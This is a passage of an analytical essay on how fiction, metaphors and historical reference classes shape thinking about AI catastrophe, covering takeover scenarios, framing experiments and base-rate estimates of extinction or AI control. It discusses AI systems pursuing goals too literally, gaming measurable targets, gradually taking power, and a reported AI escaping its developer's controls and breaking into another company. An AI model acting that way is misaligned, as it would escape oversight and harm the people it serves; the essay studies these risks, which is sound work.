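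Until the revolt, Čapek's *R.U.R.* is a story of gradual disempowerment. It also shows how people can lose their last bargaining chip. The factory's managers hope to trade the formula for making robots in return for their lives, but one of the characters has burnt it. The robots win and then find that they can't make any more robots. Čapek's main unsupported assumption is that artificial workers would come to resent their masters. In the play, they do so only after a scientist alters them.

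### Wishes that go wrong

In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the words that would stop it. He splits it with an axe, and then two brooms fetch water. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, applied the story to computers in 1960. He warned that a machine might act too fast for people to interfere, so they had better be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire".

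Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. The apprentice does want water, and his mistake is to start something without a way to stop it, whereas the couple's mistake is in the wish itself. King Midas, who turned his food and his daughter to gold, made the same mistake as the couple. Iskander Rehman, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, describes the Midas myth as a common metaphor for an AI that pursues a goal too literally.

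In these fables the magic simply works. A real system would need money, equipment and people's cooperation to flood a house, let alone a country, and people could interrupt it at many points. The sorcerer's return, which puts everything right in Goethe's poem, is probably the least useful part of the story for planning AI policy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which Kasirzadeh uses to illustrate her decisive route, resembles the Midas story. The AI's makers ask for paperclips and set no limits, so it turns the whole planet into paperclips. Butterick concludes that an AI could destroy us without any evil intentions, and that such a disaster would be comparatively easy to cause, because someone only has to describe a task incompletely.

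The second lesson looks weaker than it did when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Today's chatbots have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually understand that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want people killed to make them. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, because his AI could know exactly what its makers meant and still have no reason to care. Evidence that AI systems understand instructions is therefore a much better answer to the fable of the broom than to Bostrom's argument.

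The thought experiment has its own unsupported assumptions. Its AI has one simple goal that never changes, whereas developers train current systems on many kinds of task and get a mixture of habits that is hard to describe. The AI also has enough power to defeat everyone who objects. Bostrom meant the thought experiment to show that an intelligent system can lack good sense, and it does that well, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

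### The machine that everyone needs

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live alone in underground rooms, where a vast Machine feeds them, entertains them and lets them see each other on screens. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, people complain about faults in the music and the smell of the bathwater, then get used to both. The repair equipment also needs repair. Eventually the Machine stops, and everyone who relies on it dies.

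This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, but Forster also explains that the victims can't recover because they have become too weak and ignorant to live on the surface. Among the main characters, only a young man called Kuno sees what is coming, and his mother thinks he is being absurd. In terms of the four dates, the danger builds for generations and most people don't recognise it until the last day.

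Forster assumes that almost everyone depends on a single system and hardly anyone maintains an alternative. A few outcasts survive above ground, so the story isn't about extinction. In reality, rival countries and companies would probably run separate systems, though the same developer might have built them.

Neal Asher's Polity novels depict a much happier version of dependence on AI. *Quiet War*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the passage in Asher's *Brass Man* that explains how AIs came to rule humanity through "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". The process was mostly voluntary. People already despised their leaders and soon noticed that the AIs were better at running everything, and a revolution was hard to start because people were extremely comfortable.

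The post argues that this is far more realistic than Skynet and that our own quiet war has begun, as banks, employers and governments hand over decisions to software. Its author doesn't think current AI has goals of its own, and worries instead about a dictatorship with no dictator to overthrow. Sabien also expects people to hand over control willingly, but thinks it will end very badly.

Asher also assumes that the AIs govern well and keep doing so after nobody can remove them. If that were true, the citizens of the Polity would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense but healthy, rich and safe. Some readers would call this a catastrophe, while others would want to live there. They disagree about how much it matters for humans to be in charge, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle that.

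### A message from aliens

In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, asked newspaper readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly tell the aliens to get in touch when they landed, but they thought people were treating AI roughly that way. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger can wait because it is decades away. By late 2026, though, Christiano was warning of a takeover within three years, which makes "a few decades" look too long.

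Butterick quotes a related point from Russell about gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. As with AI and humans, the stronger party comes from the weaker one, but gorillas never designed humans, tested them or decided when to release them.

The same difference weakens the comparison with aliens. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, calls this comparison flawed because people can shape AI in ways they couldn't shape a visiting civilisation. Developers train AI systems on human data, so the systems start with human languages and concepts.

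The post then lists ways aliens could be dangerous, based on how humans treat other species. Aliens might destroy our habitat for its resources, bring diseases, or kill us through indifference or a misunderstanding. An AI seeking land and energy could destroy our habitat without bringing diseases. Considering each danger separately is more useful than asking whether AI is "like an alien" overall.

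Training on human data is a strong reason to doubt that AI would be completely incomprehensible, but it is less reassuring about what an AI would want. Human writing contains plenty of greed and deceit, and a system can learn what kindness is without being kind. Even an AI with a fully human mind could do great harm, as Cortés did when he conquered Tenochtitlan.

### Why a vivid story seems more likely than it is

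People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Most people can picture a robot uprising because they have seen several in films, but very few can picture officials gradually losing the ability to check an AI's work, a subject that would struggle to attract a film audience.

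One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments in popular books make certain dangers easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make those dangers the greatest ones. A respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that accumulate. Each of these is one person's opinion, but they fit what psychologists know about memory.

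Detail can mislead people too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion and a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

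Suppose an AI scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The whole scenario then has about a 26% chance of happening. Adding a seventh such step might make the story more convincing, but would reduce its chance to 21%. These figures apply only to that exact sequence of events. An AI takeover could happen in many ways, so finding one implausible detail in AI 2027 shows very little about takeovers in general.

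A familiar story can also make a danger seem silly. Butterick was responding to a US congressman who had justified light regulation by saying that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that killer robots and heroic rescuers leave audiences thinking that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. *The Terminator* may therefore have helped people imagine a takeover while making it harder to discuss seriously.

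### How metaphors get into policy

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by LawAI, sorts 55 analogies for AI into those about what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. They include a brain, an alien, a demon, a parrot, a slave, electricity and nuclear weapons. Each draws attention to different policies. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will probably think of safety standards, while someone who thinks of it as a strategic asset will worry about which country is ahead.

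Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can make a difference:

- **Invention.** Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its early model.
- **Research.** Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
- **The political agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by emphasising the terrible injuries. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
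- **Policy design.** The American military treated the internet as a "space", like land, sea and air, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command.
- **Laws and courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators called them collage tools full of compressed copies. Others compared them to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make copyright infringement harder to prove.

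These cases suggest that metaphors have an effect, but it is hard to tell how large. The American military might have wanted a cyber command anyway and picked the word that suited that goal. Maas also warns that any one analogy makes others harder to see, can leave out an important feature of the technology or invent one, and may stop people from understanding the technology on its own terms.

Films occasionally affect policy more directly. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether this could really happen. The general investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 2023 President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and an aide later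 said that it had given him more to worry about. Biden was already working on AI policy, so the film may have changed nothing. Still, if a film did influence a president, a survey of average viewers would not show it.

### Is crime a beast or a virus?

In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The two versions also differed in one later verb, but their statistics were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

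Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. The 18-point gap is a modest effect, about 0.18 on a standardised scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium. Most people in both groups still preferred enforcement.

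Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics. In a second experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky changed only one word, "beast" or "virus", and found a similar gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people instead gave a synonym for one of the words before reading a neutral report. In the experiments on what people wanted to investigate next, the metaphor affected their answers when it came at the start of the report but not at the end, perhaps because by then they had already made sense of the facts.

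Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. The choice of metaphor made no difference. Support for enforcement rose after people read any version. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, but the fourth, with 1,026 participants, had a good chance of finding one.

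Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one of the five policy options, a neighbourhood watch, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. After the researchers reclassified it, the combined data from their new experiment and the critics' largest one showed a gap in the expected direction, 34.0% to 29.6%.

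Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication should make readers suspicious, even when there is a good reason. A further experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it left out the neighbourhood watch and offered only police patrols or education. Among people who had read about a beast, 61.0% supported patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read about a virus. That gap is less than half the original and only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

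A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. But they left out the quarter of participants whose answers mixed both kinds of policy, and used a more lenient statistical test. When they treated the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

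The most likely explanation for all of this is that metaphors have only a small effect on opinion. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* pooled many earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude. On an evenly divided question, that is roughly the difference between 46.5% and 53.5% support. An effect of that size could decide a close referendum, but it wouldn't convince a sceptic of AI risk.

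Framing in the wider sense, which includes choosing what to emphasise about an issue, seems to be stronger. *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible ones on behaviour. The effects were smaller when people heard competing frames, as they do in most real debates. This is a practical reason to answer an analogy with a rival one, as Leong suggested to Barnett.

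### What warnings about AI do to people's views

Experiments on crime may not apply to AI, which people have seen in films since childhood and now use at work. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's own metaphors for AI and compared them with people's attitudes. Those who thought of AI as a friend, a teacher or a god tended to trust it more. But the metaphors explained only about 3% more of the variation in trust, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

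In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that stories of AI catastrophe distract people from harm AI is already doing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about current problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

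The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about current harms, which people in every group considered more likely. In one of the three experiments, there was a possible distraction effect, as people who had read the existential headlines expected current harms to have a slightly smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment.

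This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once, at least while answering a survey. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects regulators' priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that critics need to show that this talk caused the shift in attention they complain about. The success of ChatGPT, for example, could explain both the rush of investment in AI and the growing fear of it.

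Existential warnings may still be a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four of 18 messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, though it did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages only against each other, so a message could rank last and still persuade people. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, signed a petition or called a politician. They want to mobilise the public on AI risk, but that gives them no obvious reason to prefer this result. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning can raise concern about catastrophe and still be less gripping than one about losing your job.

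People who seek out the full argument can end up very worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the 89 who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the risk from unimpeded AI development. But attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence of how a similar talk would affect other people.

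The most recent tests suggest that a story can combine present and future dangers. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservatives and liberals. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the same sequence worked with men and women on both sides. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved to the AI that escaped OpenAI's controls and broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

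That sequence presents catastrophe as the end of a process listeners can already see, so they don't have to believe in a sudden revolt. But focus groups are small, and people may have liked the story because it started with things they already cared about. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a story of sudden revolt or one of slow dependence, so we can't tell from them whether watching *The Terminator* makes people expect a sudden takeover or overlook a gradual one.

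## Can past cases tell us how likely a catastrophe is?

To estimate from history how likely a disaster is, we have to count the times it could have happened but didn't, as well as the times it did. A list of rulers murdered by their bodyguards shows that bodyguards can be dangerous. To find out how dangerous, we would also need to know how many rulers with bodyguards died peacefully.

A reference class should include both the rulers who fell to small invading forces and the rulers who repelled them. Barnett asked for this kind of evidence. Without the failed expeditions, we can't use Kokotajlo's conquistador cases to estimate how often small forces win.

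### Thirteen risks and a giant nail

Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, such as turning on its employer or pursuing a badly chosen target, and gives historical disasters as precedents for each. Miller aims to show that these failures would follow patterns that have already done serious harm.

Past cases can show that a kind of event is possible. The mamluks took power in Egypt, so we know that soldiers can take over the state they serve. Some cases also show how a failure works. In China, buyers tested milk for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, so suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, and some infants died. An AI system rewarded for meeting a measurable target could find a similar shortcut.

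We can't use Miller's list to estimate how often hired powers turn on their employers. It has ten examples of this happening, nine of them military. The soldiers clearly ended up ruling most of the land they had been hired to defend in only two of those nine, the mamluks and the Germanic mercenaries in post-Roman Britain. The list also leaves out hired powers that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506. Without knowing how many there were, we can't calculate the risk, since ten betrayals would make it 50% if there were 20 hired powers in all and 1% if there were 1,000.

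One reader pointed out in the comments that bodies often fight off cancer and parasites, most companies serve their shareholders fairly well, and national guards don't control most governments. The reader thought Miller needed to explain why similar defences wouldn't work against superintelligence.

Another reader checked the story of the Soviet nail factory, which supposedly met a target set in tons by making a few enormous, useless nails. The story seems to come from a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. An economist in the discussion had heard it many times. People who collect cases because they illustrate a point are likely to pick up a few that are false.

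### Six reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the main attempt to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe from reference classes, which are groups of comparable cases. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and Freitas-Groff considers a version that does so better than humans. He produces priors, which are starting estimates that people should adjust for what they know about AI in particular. He calls the work rough and non-academic.

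His priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control of the resources humans now have. The table gives his average for each class over 50 years.

| Reference class | Extinction | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | Not estimated |
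| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Products with a serious defect, such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |

At least one of these figures must be wrong. The 30.5% is supposed to be an average of estimates between 34.3% and 69.3%.

The result also depends on how he combines the classes. The ordinary average of the extinction figures is about 4%, but the geometric mean, which gives very small numbers much more influence, is about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Both methods are defensible, so people who agree on all the history could still disagree about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

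### Why control comes out higher than extinction

Taking control is easier than killing everyone. Humans use about half of the world's land, but most other mammal species are still alive. Governments and companies control a large share of the world's wealth without exterminating anyone.

That explains only part of the gap, because the two averages are nearly the same in the species class. Most of the gap comes from the other classes. Governments, companies and the spread of automation raise the average for control, while asteroids and similar threats lower the average for extinction. A different selection of classes could have made the gap much smaller.

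The two numbers also measure different things, because the extinction figure is a probability and the control figure is mostly a share of civilisation's future value. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that he takes 5% to 60% as an estimate of how much of that value will depend on what AI systems do. Humans could still be in charge if they decided what those systems did, so 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of an AI takeover. His own rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.

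### Mammoths and island birds

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, which tests the familiar argument that humans rule the planet because they are cleverer than other animals and could lose control of it to something cleverer.

About half of all megafauna species, very large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after humans arrived. Sixty-seven percent of megafauna genera, or groups of closely related species, disappeared, which is the highest extinction figure in the study.

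Humans are only one of several intelligent species, however, and Freitas-Groff knew of no case in which another ape had wiped out a species. He also divided the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, to get about 6%, and by 450, the number of primate species, to get 0.1%. Dividing by eight treats a future AI as a typical great ape, which seems odd for a system that people fear because it would surpass every ape, including humans. But using the full 50% makes the disputed assumption that the AI would behave like humans.

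On islands, each additional species of predatory mammal that people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eating mammals had no effect. Miller's list includes more destructive invaders, such as the brown tree snake, which wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds, but the average introduced species does far less damage.

A commenter suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared would be a closer match. Freitas-Groff had looked into them and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one species out of about 18, the Neanderthals. That would be a rate of 5.6%, but he left it out because the evidence was too unclear.

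*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, explains why most predators don't exterminate their prey. Prey evolve better defences, and if they become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator usually causes an extinction only if its prey has had no time to adapt and the predator has other things to eat. Humans met both conditions in the Americas and Australia. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost the fewest species. Climate change also contributed to the extinctions, and was probably the main cause in Eurasia.

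These two conditions are more useful for thinking about AI than any of the percentages, because people can check whether they apply. An AI that needs humans to run its power stations is like a predator with only one kind of prey. Once robots can do that work, the AI no longer needs humans for it. If developers release more capable systems in small steps, people have more time to adapt to each one.

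### Counting dangerous inventions

AI is an invention, so past inventions are perhaps its most natural reference class. None has caused human extinction, but a record of zero doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff handles this with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard way to represent not knowing how often something happens. It works as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

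0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The right-hand column below uses his other calculation, the extinction rate that would leave a 1% chance of surviving all *n* inventions.

| Threatening inventions so far | Estimate for the next one | Rate that would make our survival a 1% fluke |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The answer depends almost entirely on *n*, the number of past inventions that count as threatening. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of inventions for any that might have seemed to risk something like extinction. He found ten when he grouped them into distinct categories, which gives a risk of 4.5% over the first ten years, and about 90 when he counted them individually, which gives 0.5%. He also estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied it to past inventions, which implied seven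 or eight threatening inventions and a risk of 5.9%.

Counting only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens gives an estimate of 16.7%. If no earlier invention was anything like AI, *n* is zero and the estimate stays at the initial 50%. The choice of prior matters less than the choice of which inventions to count. Starting with one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival, instead of half of each, would roughly double the estimates for ten and 100 inventions.

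Freitas-Groff thinks the result should perhaps be treated as an upper limit, because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. But people had no nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens for nearly all of that time. The count of zero is also a problem, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone. Any living researcher will therefore find no such cases, however lucky humanity has been.

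### Who chooses the class?

People can choose reference classes in good faith and still get opposite answers. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* also draws on biology, but it looks at how powerful creatures learn to live with each other, and concludes that a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* extrapolates from the death tolls of wars since 1400. An earlier analysis by the same author had found astronomically low odds of extinction, and anyone who classed an AI takeover as a war could use figures like those to dismiss the risk.

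Yudkowsky called this sort of dispute "reference class tennis" in a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The outside view means predicting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the one at hand. Yudkowsky accepted that it works for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished in the past. Each new essay is much like the earlier ones, and there are plenty of earlier ones to go by.

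Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI doesn't belong to any class of past events. One forum user had grouped belief in it with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and predicted that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that his class was the right one. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

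Yudkowsky also complained that people look for a class of cases that supports what they already believe, then use the name "outside view" to discourage further argument. Hanson replied that he had discussed other arguments for years and wasn't trying to end the conversation. He added that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions too, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should check how well those had worked in the past. Hanson is right that people who reason about causes still have to choose categories. But his own forecast rested on four cases spread over hundreds of millions of years, which is much weaker evidence than a large set of similar cases, such as student essays.

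Kokotajlo similarly argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the outside view would work much better for AGI if we had already seen it arrive many times. He was responding to someone who claimed that we must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI arrive, which he thought was backwards.

Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class is a starting point for discussion and shouldn't settle the question, since the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread across classes still suggests a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who think the fate of other animals is the best guide should be more worried about AI.

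The last of these is his best reply. The range is less helpful because 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 would justify very different policies, and the averages depend on weights he chose himself. Tom Davidson had the same difficulty when he used reference classes to forecast when AGI would arrive, in a report for Open Philanthropy. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other assumptions he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%, and he warned that other people using his method would get different results.

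Adjusting their priors doesn't necessarily make people agree either. Suppose an argument about AI convinces people to multiply their odds of extinction by four. Someone who starts at 4% moves to about 14%, while someone who starts at 0.03% moves to 0.12%. One critic in the forum discussion thought AI differed so much from these classes that the priors could create a false sense of security. Freitas-Groff's final estimates were higher than his priors.

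### Estimates since then

Steinhardt's later estimate is the closest in kind. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. He then added ten percentage points for AI because, like many causes of past catastrophes, it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate.

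Two-thirds of Steinhardt's 15% comes from his judgement about AI and one-third from counting past cases. The count also depends on the starting date. His data include nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the 20th century, but only one of each in the second half. The death of 10% of humanity would also fall far short of extinction.

Most other recent figures are judgements that aren't based on counting past cases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points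 of that. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked AI models the question from the 2023 survey and got an estimate of 10%.

These numbers are surprisingly close to Freitas-Groff's 4%, but they don't confirm it. They cover different outcomes and periods, and the people and models that produced them were exposed to many of the same arguments.

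### Can a count of events measure a slow decline?

Steinhardt's definitions show how easily a count of catastrophes can leave out slow ones. He began with 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, including six systems of slavery or other forced labour. He then kept only those that killed at least 1% in under a decade. The 17 that remained were all wars, famines or epidemics, so the count no longer included forced labour, in which people lost control of their lives for generations.

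A longer time limit could include some of those cases, but not the declining monarchs or the voteless citizens of oil states. Gradual disempowerment doesn't have to kill anyone, so a count of deaths would miss it however often it happened.

Freitas-Groff's figures for control are better suited to a gradual process, because a share of control can rise slowly. But he needed a figure for 50 years, and humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. He gave half the weight to the idea that AI would move no faster than a biological species, which makes the 50-year effect zero. He gave the other half to the idea that AI could fit the equivalent of all human history into 50 years, because it would perform as many computations. We can't tell from the megafauna extinctions which idea is right.

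Steinhardt also considered whether calendar years are the right unit. World output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should have become far more common, and he saw no sign of that. But we can't infer from his data what would happen if AI made growth much faster.

Researchers can count slow processes if they follow every case from the start. For example, they could take all the monarchies that existed in 1800 and record each year whether the monarch could still dismiss a government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 40 monarchs lost that power within a century. That is an average risk of about 1.4% a year, or 29% over 25 years. Medical researchers use the same approach, called survival analysis, to include patients who are still alive when a study ends.

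An average rate assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but in a slow decline the later years are more dangerous. In the earlier worked example of falling resilience, the count of collapses could stay at zero for 12 years, while measuring resilience would reveal the decline in the first year.
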